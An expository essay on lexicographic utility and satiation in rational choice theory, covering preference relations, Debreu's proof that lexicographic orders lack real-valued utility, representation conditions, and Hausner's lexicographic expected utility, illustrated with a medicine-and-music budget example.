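# Lexicographic Utility and Satiation in Rational Choice

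## Preferences, utility and the maximising agent

Lexicographic utility describes an agent whose wants come in a strict order. The agent compares two options by its first want and considers the second only if they tie on the first, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. An agent is satiated when it has enough of a good that more would be no better for it. Both ideas are hard to fit into the standard theory of rational choice, in which a single number represents everything the agent cares about and more is usually better.

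An agent has 100 to spend on medicine (good 1), which costs 10 a unit, and music (good 2), which costs 5 a unit. A bundle is a pair of amounts, medicine first, so (4, 12) means four units of medicine and twelve of music, which together cost 100. Spending everything on medicine buys (10, 0), and spending it all on music buys (0, 20). What the agent should buy depends on how its wants for the two goods relate, and describing that relation precisely requires some definitions.

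### Preference relations

Economic theory starts from comparisons and introduces numbers later. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe an agent's preferences as its answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the agent must answer that it prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or regards them as equally desirable. It cannot say how strongly it prefers an option, so the answers give only a ranking. The agent can also have preferences between options without facing a real choice between them, just as people have preferences among the paintings in a museum they will never visit.

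One symbol is enough to record all the answers. Write x ≽ y when x is at least as good as y for the agent. The other two relations follow from it:

- Strict preference, x ≻ y, holds when x ≽ y but not y ≽ x.
- Indifference, x ∼ y, holds when both x ≽ y and y ≽ x.

A preference relation ≽ must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both), meaning that the agent has ranked every pair of options. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z.

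The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A. The dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, which leaves her with her original stamp and 30 cents poorer. The argument works only if she is willing to pay something at every step, however often she has already paid. Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, adds that it applies only where somebody actually makes the agent that sequence of offers, and he treats it as an interesting idea more than a proof.

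People often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein put 36 questions online, one for each pair among nine holiday packages, and by April 2018 only 15% of about 1,300 respondents had answered without any violation. The median respondent was inconsistent over 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. Some of this is an effect of presentation, since a quarter of respondents were inconsistent over a set in which two packages were identical except for the order in which their features were listed. Osborne and Rubinstein also remark that many of the consistent answers fit a simple principle, such as going by price alone, or going by the city first and using the food to break ties. They suggest that such principles may be easier to apply consistently than complicated ones, though they give no count, so the evidence is only suggestive. If they are right, strict priority is one way people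 manage to be consistent.

Completeness is the more doubtful of the two as a requirement of rationality. An agent may have no judgement about, for example, whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require a judgement about every pair. Lacking a judgement is different from being indifferent, since an indifferent agent judges the two options to be equally good.

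### Utility functions

A utility function u assigns a real number to each option. It represents the agent's preferences when

u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if x ≽ y,

so that better options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same number.

With finitely many options, every complete and transitive preference relation has a utility function that represents it. To build one, we can assign 1 to the worst options, 2 to the worst of those remaining, and so on until every option has a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences says that the representation can fail even for a finite set, and cites a lexicographic example by the economist Gérard Debreu. This seems to be a mistake, because Debreu's example needs a continuum of options and the method above works for every finite set. With infinitely many options the representation can fail, and the textbook example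 is a preference that gives one finely divisible good strict priority over another.

Suppose the agent with 100 to spend ranks bundles by multiplying the two amounts. Then (4, 12) gets 48, (3, 14) gets 42 and (4, 0) gets 0. Squaring these numbers gives 2,304, 1,764 and 0, which changes the gaps but not the ranking, so the squared function represents the same preferences. The same is true of any transformation that keeps higher numbers higher. Economists call a utility function ordinal when only its ranking matters. It makes no sense to read 48 against 42 as "slightly better", because the difference of 6 depends on which function was chosen. The ranking is enough when the agent knows for certain what each choice will bring, since the agent only needs to find the bundle at the top.

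### What maximising describes

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, says that people maximise utility when they rank no feasible option above the one they choose. The phrase does not describe a motive, though it sounds like one. In the chapter's example, Jill takes a banana over an apple. The banana gets the higher utility number because she prefers it, and the number is no part of her reason for preferring it. Someone who spends all 100 on medicine for a stranger may therefore be maximising utility just as much as someone who spends it on music for herself.

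Economists inherited the misleading word "utility" from the utilitarians, some of whom used it to mean a sensation with a certain intensity and duration. Early in the twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure such a quantity, so social scientists should only compare things as better or worse. Economists came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a way of writing it down.

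Maximising need not involve a calculation either. When told that real people don't maximise anything, economists usually reply that people need only behave as if they did. Rubinstein sets out what this requires of people's choices. A consistent agent who picks x from a set of options will pick x again if some of the other options are removed. If an agent's choices are always consistent in this sense, and they cover at least every set of two or three options, then there is a preference relation whose top option the agent always picks, however it actually decides. The proof defines x ≽ y to mean that the agent picks x from {x, y}. If three options formed a cycle, any pick from all three would be inconsistent with a choice from one of the pairs, so there are no cycles.

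The test does rule out some agents, such as a guest who always takes the second-best item on the plate out of politeness. From a, b and c, in that order of merit, he takes b, but if a is removed he takes c, although b is still there. A diner whom Rubinstein borrows from Luce and Raiffa is harder to judge. Offered steak tartare or chicken, he orders chicken, but when frogs' legs are also on the menu, he orders the steak tartare. His choices fail the test, yet he has a good reason for them, since a kitchen that serves frogs' legs probably has a cook he can trust with raw beef. The natural solution is to count steak tartare from the better kitchen as a different dish. That is reasonable here, but if every new menu may turn every dish into a new option, then any pattern of choice maximises something and every agent counts as a maximiser.

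Some economists, following Paul Samuelson in 1938, wanted to define preference as choice. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives Romeo as a good counterexample. Although he could elope with Juliet, he takes poison because he believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping with her. Choices depend on both preferences and beliefs, so a choice by itself is imperfect evidence of a preference.

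Under the thin definition, a maximiser is an agent that chooses an option to which it prefers no available alternative. Because this definition does not involve numbers, an agent can be a maximiser even if no utility function represents its preferences, which matters a good deal for strict priority.

### Lotteries and expected utility

Often the agent does not know what its choice will bring. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes: a delivery of medicine that arrives with probability 0.9 and goes missing with probability 0.1 is a lottery. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

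EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

The expected-utility rule is to prefer the lottery for which this sum is greater.

Ordinal utilities record only the order of preference, so they cannot be used to rank gambles by their average utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, one 50-50 gamble has outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another has outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. But replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the gambles.

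The rule therefore needs a cardinal utility function, one in which the relative sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful. The standard method derives one from the agent's preferences between lotteries. For example, an agent might like a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer it a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble on the other two, and adjust the odds until it is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could then be 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so au + b serves as well as u for any positive a.

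In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern offered a theorem to explain why an agent should rank lotteries by expected utility. If an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two further conditions, there is a cardinal utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. One of the two further conditions is a form of continuity, which conflicts with strict priority.

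### Three ways to relate two wants

In the medicine and music example, each want on its own gives an obvious ranking by amount. There are at least three ways to combine the two rankings into preferences over whole bundles.

The agent can put both wants on one scale, as the multiplying agent above does. It will give up medicine for enough music. If it starts at (4, 12) and drops to three units of medicine, it needs sixteen units of music to be equally well off, since 3 × 16 is again 48. With 100 to spend, it buys (5, 10), which scores 50, more than any other affordable bundle.

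Alternatively, the agent can put medicine strictly first. Under this lexicographic rule, x ≻ y if x has more medicine than y, or if x has the same amount of medicine and more music. With any number of criteria, the agent goes through them in a fixed order and ranks two options by the first criterion on which they differ. If they differ on none, it is indifferent. The resulting ranking is complete and transitive. For transitivity, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z. If x has more medicine than y, then x has more than z, since y has at least as much as z. If x and y tie on medicine but y has more than z, then x also has more than z. If all three tie on medicine, they are ranked by music, and that ranking is transitive.

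An agent that wants both medicine and music can also decline to rank one want against the other. It then considers bundle x at least as good as bundle y only when x has at least as much of both goods. Osborne and Rubinstein call this the unanimity rule. The rule is transitive but not complete, because the agent has no preference between two bundles when one has more medicine and the other has more music, and it doesn't regard them as equally good either.

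Three affordable bundles are enough to tell the three agents apart.

| Bundle (medicine, music) | Cost | One scale (medicine × music) | Medicine strictly first | Wants not ranked against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 12) | 100 | best (48) | best | better than (4, 0) |
| (3, 14) | 100 | second (42) | worst | unranked against both others |
| (4, 0) | 40 | worst (0) | second | worse than (4, 12) |

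The agents disagree over (3, 14) and (4, 0). The agent that puts medicine first prefers (4, 0), because no amount of music makes up for a missing unit of medicine. Given 100 to spend, it buys ten units of medicine and no music. For the agent that leaves its wants unranked, no affordable bundle is better than one that spends the whole 100, so it may choose any bundle on the budget line from (10, 0) to (0, 20).

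A utility function can sometimes represent strict priority. If the goods come only in whole units and nobody can buy more than 20 units of music, the formula 21 × medicine + music represents the medicine-first agent, because one unit of medicine adds 21 and the most that music can add is 20. The three bundles in the table get 96, 77 and 84. So we can't tell from the utility function alone whether an agent trades its wants off against each other or ranks them in strict order.

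Some ways of combining wants don't produce a preference relation. An agent with three criteria, for example, could prefer whichever of two options wins on at least two of them. If the criteria rank three options as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two criteria to one. The agent's preferences then form a cycle, like the stamp collector's.

Every agent so far would prefer a bundle with more of both goods, whatever bundle it has, so none of them ever has enough. Medicine is usually different. Suppose four units cure the agent and a fifth does nothing for it. At four units it has enough medicine, meaning that no further amount would be any better. Having enough depends on what the agent wants, not on its budget. An agent that stops at ten units because its money has run out, but would gladly take an eleventh, does not have enough. Sometimes going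 past enough does harm. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an agent that has one ideal option in mind and ranks all the others by how close they are to it. A listener who likes a certain amount of music in the day and dislikes an excess as much as a shortage would be such an agent.

An agent can have priority without satiation, or satiation without priority. Suppose an agent that puts medicine first has 100 to spend, and four units of medicine cost 40. It will spend the remaining 60 on more medicine if it can never have enough, but on a second want if four units are enough. So there are two questions to ask about a maximiser. How are its choices, and the numbers that might represent them, affected if one want always comes before another? And how are they affected if a want can be satisfied?

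## Why a lexicographic order has no real-valued utility function

When both goods come in whole units and nobody can buy more than 20 units of music, the formula 21 × medicine + music represents the agent that puts medicine first. Suppose instead that a bundle can contain any non-negative real amount of each good. The agent compares bundles as before, and its preferences are still complete and transitive. But Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no assignment of one real number to each bundle reproduces this ranking.

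Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, quote a history according to which economists since Vilfredo Pareto and Irving Fisher took it for granted that a utility function could represent any system of indifference curves. Herman Wold, writing in 1943–44, seems to have been the first to see that this requires assumptions. The older view persisted in textbooks. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, cites the finance theorists Fama and Miller as asserting that completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function.

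### Debreu's argument

Suppose that some function u did represent the medicine-first agent.

1. Take any amount r of medicine. The agent prefers (r, 1) to (r, 0), because the two bundles tie on medicine and the first has more music. So u(r, 1) is greater than u(r, 0), and there is an interval of the number line between them. Call it the interval of r.
2. Take any larger amount s. The agent prefers (s, 0) to (r, 1), because s is more medicine than r. So u(s, 0) is greater than u(r, 1), and the interval of s begins above the point where the interval of r ends. No two intervals overlap.
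3. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). Pick one from each. Since the intervals don't overlap, different amounts of medicine get different rationals.
4. There are then at least as many rationals as there are amounts of medicine. But the rationals are countable, meaning that we can list them as a first, a second, a third and so on, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list contains all the real numbers. So u cannot exist.

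The proof uses only two levels of music. Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, gives an example with only two criteria. The first takes any value above 0 and up to 1, the second is either 0 or 1, and there is still no utility function.

A lexicographic order has no real-valued utility function because the real line cannot hold enough separate intervals. Each amount of medicine needs an interval of positive length to itself, and only countably many separate intervals fit on the line. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, finds a standard graduate textbook that wrongly explains the result by saying that a plane has too many points to fit on a line. Cantor discovered that every point of the plane can be given a different real number.

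### The general condition

A complete and transitive preference has a real-valued utility function if and only if some countable set of options is order-dense, a theorem that Mandler credits to Birkhoff (1948) and Debreu (1954). A set of options is order-dense if, whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y), the set contains an option d with x ≽ d ≽ y. This option ranks strictly between x and y or ties with one of them.

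To see why countably many markers are enough, list them as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. Give an option x two points against a marker if x is better than the marker, one point if they tie and none if x is worse. Then halve the weight from each marker to the next and add up:

u(x) = s₁(x)/2 + s₂(x)/4 + s₃(x)/8 + …,

where sₙ(x) is the score of x against dₙ. The sum is always finite. If x ≻ y, then x scores at least as well as y against every marker and strictly better against the one between them, so u(x) > u(y). If x ∼ y, all their scores agree.

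Conversely, we can construct countably many markers from any utility function. For each pair of rational numbers, we pick an option whose utility lies between them, if there is one. Where utility jumps from one option to the next with no option in between, we also add the option at the top of the jump. There are only countably many jumps, because each one skips a rational number that no other jump skips.

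For the agent that ranks bundles by multiplying the amounts of medicine and music, the countably many bundles with rational amounts of both goods are enough to serve as markers. For the medicine-first agent, a marker between (r, 1) and (r, 0) must contain exactly r of medicine, so each of the uncountably many amounts of medicine requires a separate marker.

If there are only countably many options, the options themselves can serve as the markers. Every complete and transitive preference over them therefore has a utility function, including lexicographic ones. In *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture proofs, Dean constructs one by going through the options in a list and giving each a number that fits its rank among those already numbered. This is always possible because there is another number between any two numbers.

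### Continuity

Under certainty, a preference is continuous if a strict preference survives small enough changes in the options. The medicine-first agent prefers (4, 12) to (4, 0). Add any trace of medicine to the second bundle and the preference flips:

(4 + 1/n, 0) ≻ (4, 12) for every n, however large.

As n grows, the bundles on the left approach (4, 0), which the agent ranks below (4, 12). So the preference holds for every bundle in the sequence but reverses at the limit.

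A continuous utility function cannot represent such an agent. If u(4, 12) were greater than u(4, 0), continuity would keep the utility of every bundle close enough to (4, 0) below u(4, 12) as well. Debreu's argument is still needed to rule out a discontinuous function, because some discontinuous preferences do have utility functions. For example, the preferences of an agent that cares only whether it has at least four units of medicine are discontinuous at four, but we can represent them by assigning 1 to bundles with at least four units and 0 to the rest.

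Continuity is thus sufficient but not necessary for a utility function. Dean's proof of sufficiency covers options that form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose x ≻ y and no option ranks strictly between them. The midpoint of the line from x to y must then be at least as good as x or no better than y. The proof replaces x with the midpoint in the first case and y in the second, then repeats the step on the shorter line. The two ends converge to a single point, which by continuity is both at least as good as x and no better than y. That would make y at least as good as x, contradicting x ≻ y. So under a continuous preference, some option always ranks between any two that are strictly ranked, and continuity then lets bundles with rational coordinates serve as markers.

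The medicine-first agent's preferences are discontinuous, but small changes can reverse them only between bundles that tie exactly on medicine. Its preference for (4, 12) over (3, 14) survives small changes because the bundles differ by a whole unit of medicine. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) defines a property weaker than continuity, called mild continuity, which concerns only pairs of options that differ on every criterion. Uyanik and Khan distinguish several other conditions also called continuity, including the Archimedean axiom for lotteries, and an agent can meet one of them and fail another.

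### Indifference curves

An indifference curve joins all the bundles that are equally good. For the multiplying agent, (4, 12) and (3, 16) lie on the same curve, and the curve's slope gives the rate at which the agent will exchange one good for the other. The medicine-first agent is indifferent between two bundles only if they contain the same amounts of both goods, so each of its indifference curves is a single point and it has no such rate.

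Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, give the intuitive explanation that a lexicographic order has no utility function because every utility function has indifference curves and a lexicographic rule allows none. Mandler's work shows that this can't be the whole reason. He describes an agent that compares bundles using an ordered list of yes-or-no criteria, each met when a bundle contains at least a certain amount of one good. The list might begin with "at least 4 of medicine", then "at least 10 of music", and it eventually includes every rational amount of each good. The agent chooses between two bundles by the first criterion that only one of them meets. Two different bundles must contain different amounts of some good, and there is a rational number between those amounts, so some criterion always separates the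 bundles and this agent is never indifferent between them either.

Yet it has a utility function. Write 1 for each criterion that a bundle meets and 0 for each that it fails, and read the resulting string as the digits of a number after the point, in base 3. The first digit on which two bundles differ outweighs all the later digits together, so the numbers rank the bundles as the agent does. (In base 2, the strings 1000… and 0111… would give the same number.)

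The two agents choose differently between (4.01, 0) and (4, 12). The medicine-first agent takes the first bundle because it has an extra hundredth of a unit of medicine. Mandler's agent finds that both bundles contain at least 4 units of medicine, moves on to music and takes the second. It can do this because its list of criteria alternates between the two goods. To put medicine strictly first, the list would need infinitely many criteria about medicine before the first one about music. The digits of a real number form a single infinite sequence, so they can't record the results of two infinite lists of criteria placed one after the other.

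### When a single number is enough

If medicine comes only in whole units while music is perfectly divisible, one number per bundle is enough, even when there is no upper limit on music. Zheng, in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, gives the formula

u(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + arctan(x₂)/π.

The arctangent rises with x₂ but stays between −π/2 and π/2, so the second term always varies by less than 1, while one more unit of medicine adds exactly 1. The bundles (4, 12), (4, 0) and (3, 14) have utilities of about 4.47, 4 and 3.48, which matches the medicine-first order.

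The top criterion doesn't need a smallest step, provided that its values are countable. Suppose medicine can take any rational value between 0 and 1, and music any real value in the same range. List the rationals as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and reserve for qₖ an interval of length 1/2ᵏ. Set the intervals out along the line in order of the size of the rationals, and let music decide the position within each. The intervals fit because their lengths add up to 1. As a formula, the utility of (qₖ, y) is the total length reserved for all rationals smaller than qₖ, plus y/2 times 1/2ᵏ. (Zheng's printed formula adds up the lengths for the rationals that come earlier in the list, which ranks bundles by their place in the list; the sum has to run over the smaller rationals.)

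Zheng's theorem applies to any number of criteria that each take infinitely many values. The lexicographic order then has a utility function if and only if every criterion except the last takes countably many values. Where some criteria have only a few values, as in Knoblauch's example, the existence of a utility function depends on whether uncountably many values of the top criterion are each shared by options that differ on the next criterion. On the budget line, where an agent must spend exactly 100, each amount of medicine comes with only one amount of music. There are no ties to break, so the amount of medicine is itself a utility function for those bundles.

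With finitely many levels of each criterion, a weighted sum is enough, and Kohli and Jedidi work out exactly how large the weights must be. Number the criteria from the most important down, and give criterion k the weight wₖ. The sum w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ represents the lexicographic order if and only if, for every criterion that has another below it,

wₖ × (smallest step of xₖ) > the sum, over all lower criteria j, of wⱼ × (full range of xⱼ).

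In words, the least possible gain on one criterion must outweigh the greatest possible loss on everything beneath it.

Suppose x₁ moves in steps of 0.01 and x₂ runs from 0 to 1,000 with a weight of 1. One step in x₁ must outweigh the full range of x₂, so 0.01 × w₁ must exceed 1,000 and w₁ must exceed 100,000. If the steps shrink to 0.001, w₁ must exceed a million, and as they shrink towards zero the necessary weight grows without limit. Adding criteria also requires larger weights. If a third criterion, also in steps of 0.01, ranks above these two, and the middle one has a range of 1,000 and a weight of 100,001, the top weight must exceed 10,000,200,000. The same method turns a clock time into a single number, with weights of 3,600 for hours, 60 for minutes and 1 for seconds. These weights preserve the order of times because minutes and seconds never reach 60.

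These weights are a poor measure of how much the agent cares about each criterion. Any w₁ above 100,000 produces the same ranking, so raising w₁ from 100,001 to 200,000 does not mean that the agent values the first criterion twice as much. For this reason, Kohli and Jedidi warn market researchers against treating such weights as the worth of a product's features. When they simulated lexicographic buyers who sometimes err and fitted weights with a standard procedure, the procedure usually gave zero weight to all features but one.

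### Richer scales

A list of real numbers can represent a lexicographic order even though a single number cannot. John Chipman proposed in 1960 that a utility should be such a list, compared lexicographically. The medicine-first agent needs two numbers, the amount of medicine followed by the amount of music, and an agent who ranks n goods this way needs n numbers. Knoblauch compares the list to a team of executives. The top executive chooses between two alternatives unless she is indifferent, in which case her deputy chooses, and so on down the team. The i-th number in the list is the i-th executive's utility.

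Chipman proved that every complete and transitive preference has a representation of this kind. Varma points out that even a countably infinite list of real numbers is not always enough, and Chipman allowed uncountably long lists. The simplest general construction gives each option x a list with one entry for each option z, which is 1 if x is at least as good as z and 0 if not. This list is as long as the set of options, so it mostly restates the preference. Chipman nevertheless thought lists were more natural than real-valued utility. *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* reports his objection to the standard theory: requiring real numbers amounts to requiring a countable order-dense set, and countability has no intuitive economic meaning.

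A different remedy keeps one number per bundle and enlarges the stock of numbers. An infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. There are none among the reals, but logicians can extend the reals with a number larger than all of them, keep the ordinary laws of arithmetic, and take its reciprocal, ε. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows that

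u(r, s) = r + εs

then represents the lexicographic order of the plane. If two bundles differ in medicine, the difference is an ordinary positive number, and ε times any difference in music is smaller. If they tie on medicine, the ε terms decide. A third good adds a term in ε². The whole-unit formula had the same form: divided by 21, it becomes medicine + music/21, with 1/21 small enough to serve as ε. With divisible goods no real number is small enough. Every positive infinitesimal works equally well, though, so ε no more measures the importance of music than the weight of 100,001 measured that of medicine.

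Mandler's yes-or-no criteria give a third scale and a way to measure how complicated a preference is, by counting the fewest criteria, applied in order, that reproduce it. A preference with 1,000 levels needs only ten, since ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 cases, whereas ranking the levels pair by pair would take 499,500 comparisons. An ordinary consumer preference with a continuous utility function needs one infinite sequence of criteria. The medicine-first preference needs two such sequences, one after the other, which is still a countable number of criteria for uncountably many levels. By this measure it is nearly as concise as the textbook preferences that have utility functions.

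An agent that works through the criteria one at a time will find any difference in medicine after finitely many steps, but if two bundles contain exactly the same amount of medicine, it will keep checking forever and never reach music. Mandler accepts that no real procedure can run through more than one infinite sequence. A medicine-first agent therefore needs either a coarser scale for medicine or another way to recognise an exact tie.

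### Axioms that single out lexicographic preferences

Axioms can also specify the conditions an agent's preferences must meet to be lexicographic. Peter Fishburn gave the first well-known set in 1975. Its central condition, noncompensation, requires that a preference between two options depend only on which criteria favour each option, not on how strongly they favour it. If x beats y on exactly the criteria on which w beats z, and y beats x on exactly the criteria on which z beats w, then the agent must rank x against y as it ranks w against z.

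Noncompensation alone doesn't produce a strict order of priority among criteria. An agent that prefers whichever option is better on most of three criteria also satisfies it, but that agent's preferences can form a cycle. Once we also require transitivity, the problem resembles the one in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, with criteria in place of voters. As Goswami and colleagues describe the proof, Fishburn looks for the smallest set of criteria that can decide a comparison by itself and shows that it contains just one criterion, which is a dictator. When two options tie on that criterion, a second one decides, and Fishburn called the result a "hierarchy of dictators".

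An axiom that forbids trade-offs comes close to assuming the conclusion, so Goswami and colleagues look for something weaker. For two goods, they prove that a complete and transitive preference is lexicographic if and only if it has three properties:

- More of either good is always better.
- The preference is mildly continuous.
- Every closed "unhappy set" includes certain marginal improvements.

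An unhappy set is a set of bundles such that the agent prefers everything outside it to everything inside, and it is closed if it contains its own boundary. Suppose a closed unhappy set contains (3, 14) and (4, 10). The third property requires it also to contain some bundle with 14 of music and slightly more than 3 of medicine. The medicine-first agent satisfies this property because (3.1, 14) has less medicine than (4, 10), which makes it a worse bundle, so it must also be in the set. The multiplying agent violates the property. The bundles that score at most 42 form a closed unhappy set containing both (3, 14), which scores 42, and (4, 10), which scores 40, but any bundle with 14 of music and more than 3 of medicine scores above 42 and is outside the set.

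The first property excludes an agent that cares only about medicine. Such an agent's preference is continuous and has the utility function u = x₁. With more than two goods, a further axiom is necessary. If the agent prefers one option to another when both have the minimum amount of some other good, then raising that good equally in both must not reverse the preference.

### Is the missing function a defect of rationality?

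Knoblauch reports an argument that reasonable people cannot have lexicographic preferences, since reasonable preferences should have a utility function. That premise needs a defence, and it is hard to find one. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, separates the axioms of utility theory into those that one may view as criteria of consistency and coherence and those that are structural or simplifying assumptions. Completeness and transitivity plausibly belong to the first group, although completeness is open to doubt. The requirement of a countable order-dense set looks much more like a structural assumption. The medicine-first agent's preferences lack such a set, yet no dealer can lead the agent round a cycle of trades. The agent can also find a best bundle in any closed and bounded set of options by taking the bundles with the most medicine and, among those, the one with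 the most music.

Whether a utility function exists also depends on facts unrelated to the agent's reasoning. The agent has one if the pharmacy dispenses medicine in hundredths of a unit, but not if the pharmacy can dispense any real-valued amount. The agent follows the same rule for the same reasons in both cases, so it would be strange if lacking a utility function in the second case made the agent irrational.

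A better objection is that the agent would give up all its music for a trace of medicine too small to notice. Goswami and colleagues regard this as the main reason why the refusal to compensate seems unreasonable, though they add that the refusal does no harm where the available options never differ by tiny amounts. But the objection applies equally to an agent that maximises 100,001 × medicine + music, which has a real-valued utility function and gives up 1,000 units of music for a hundredth of a unit of medicine. If anything is wrong with such an agent, it is how little it values music.

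The assumption that preferences must be continuous also affects how researchers treat evidence. Goswami and colleagues cite studies of health-care choices in which researchers sometimes deleted answers that looked lexicographic because their statistical models could not accommodate them. Those answers may have come from people who knew exactly what they wanted. In Kohli and Jedidi's data on consumers' ratings of hypothetical notebook computers, one subject in five followed a standard lexicographic rule, and two thirds followed either that rule or a variant, such as one with a threshold above which more of a feature no longer counts.

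## Lexicographic expected utility

The agent that puts medicine first can have a real-valued utility function if medicine comes in whole units and the agent knows what each choice will bring. But lotteries make every good finely divisible, because they can offer a one-half or even a one-in-a-billion chance of a single unit. An agent with strict priorities therefore needs a different theory of expected utility.

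### The axiom that forces a single scale

Write αp + (1 − α)r for the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, list von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries. The other two, in a form close to theirs, are:

- Independence: p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for any lottery r and any α above 0. If two lotteries give the same thing when a coin lands heads, only what they give on tails can affect the ranking.
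- The Archimedean axiom, or continuity for lotteries: if p ≽ q ≽ r, there is some α from 0 to 1 at which the agent is indifferent between q and αp + (1 − α)r.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if some real-valued utility function ranks lotteries by its expected value as the agent does.

The Archimedean axiom puts everything on a single scale. Measuring utility by gambles, as with the three holidays, works only if every lottery is exactly as good as some gamble between the best outcome b and the worst outcome w, and the axiom guarantees that such a gamble exists. Independence implies that a higher chance of b is always better, so each lottery gets just one number. Independence also lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble between b and w, which makes the utility of the lottery the average of the utilities of its outcomes.

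Without the axiom, the number may not exist. Suppose the medicine-first agent compares lotteries by expected medicine and, if they tie, by expected music. It prefers (5, 0) to (4, 12) and (4, 12) to (4, 0). A gamble that gives (5, 0) with probability α and (4, 0) otherwise yields 4 + α units of medicine on average and no music. If α is positive, however small, the agent prefers this gamble to (4, 12). If α is zero, the gamble is (4, 0), which is worse than (4, 12). So no value of α makes the agent indifferent between the gamble and (4, 12).

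*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) reports the argument that theorists may have adopted this axiom more for mathematical convenience than because people behave as it requires. In the axiom's favour, nearly everyone runs small risks of death for small conveniences, which suggests that few people give anything strict priority.

### Hausner's theorem

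In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if we drop the Archimedean axiom and keep the other three, the agent still ranks lotteries by expected utility, but each outcome has a list of utilities, (u₁, u₂, …, u_d). To compare lotteries, we take the expected value at each level separately, then compare the resulting lists lexicographically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers the case with one level. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) notes that they had briefly considered lexicographic utility in 1947.

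Lexicographic preferences break the Archimedean axiom, and the theorem also implies the converse. If an agent satisfies the first three axioms but its preferences cannot be represented by expected utility on a single scale, those preferences must be lexicographic.

Blume and colleagues sketch a proof for n outcomes, using an argument from Peter Fishburn, that makes it clear where the levels come from.

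1. Treat each lottery as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the first n − 1 determine the last, so the points lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions.
2. For every pair with p ≻ q, draw the arrow from q to p. By independence, these arrows and their positive multiples form a convex cone that does not contain zero.
3. By a standard result in geometry, some linear function never decreases along any of these arrows and increases along at least one. Call it u₁.
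4. If u₁ increases along all of them, one utility is enough. If it stays constant along some, those arrows connect lotteries that tie at the first level. Repeat the third step on those arrows alone to get u₂, and so on.

Each repetition is in a space with at least one fewer dimension, so there are at most n − 1 levels. A single utility is therefore enough when there are only two possible outcomes.

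The utilities in the list are less tightly fixed than an ordinary cardinal utility, for which we may change only the zero and the unit. With several levels, we may also add to any level any multiple of the levels above it, but never of the levels below it. (In matrix terms, we may multiply the list by a lower-triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries and then add a constant list.) These additions don't change the ranking, because a lower level matters only when all the higher levels tie, and then the added amount is the same for both options.

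For example, we can replace the medicine-first agent's utilities (medicine, music) with (medicine, music + 10 × medicine). The bundles (4, 12) and (3, 14) then have utilities (4, 52) and (3, 44). The first bundle now has higher utility at both levels, although it contains less music. So there is no fact about how much second-level utility the agent sacrifices when it takes the extra medicine. Second-level utilities are comparable only between lotteries that tie at the first level.

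### When the list is finite

Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem for an arbitrary set of outcomes and say that a finite number of levels is always enough. This is true if the set is finite. For infinitely many outcomes, Blume and colleagues say we need either a further axiom, which Fishburn supplied in 1971, or a list that may be infinitely long.

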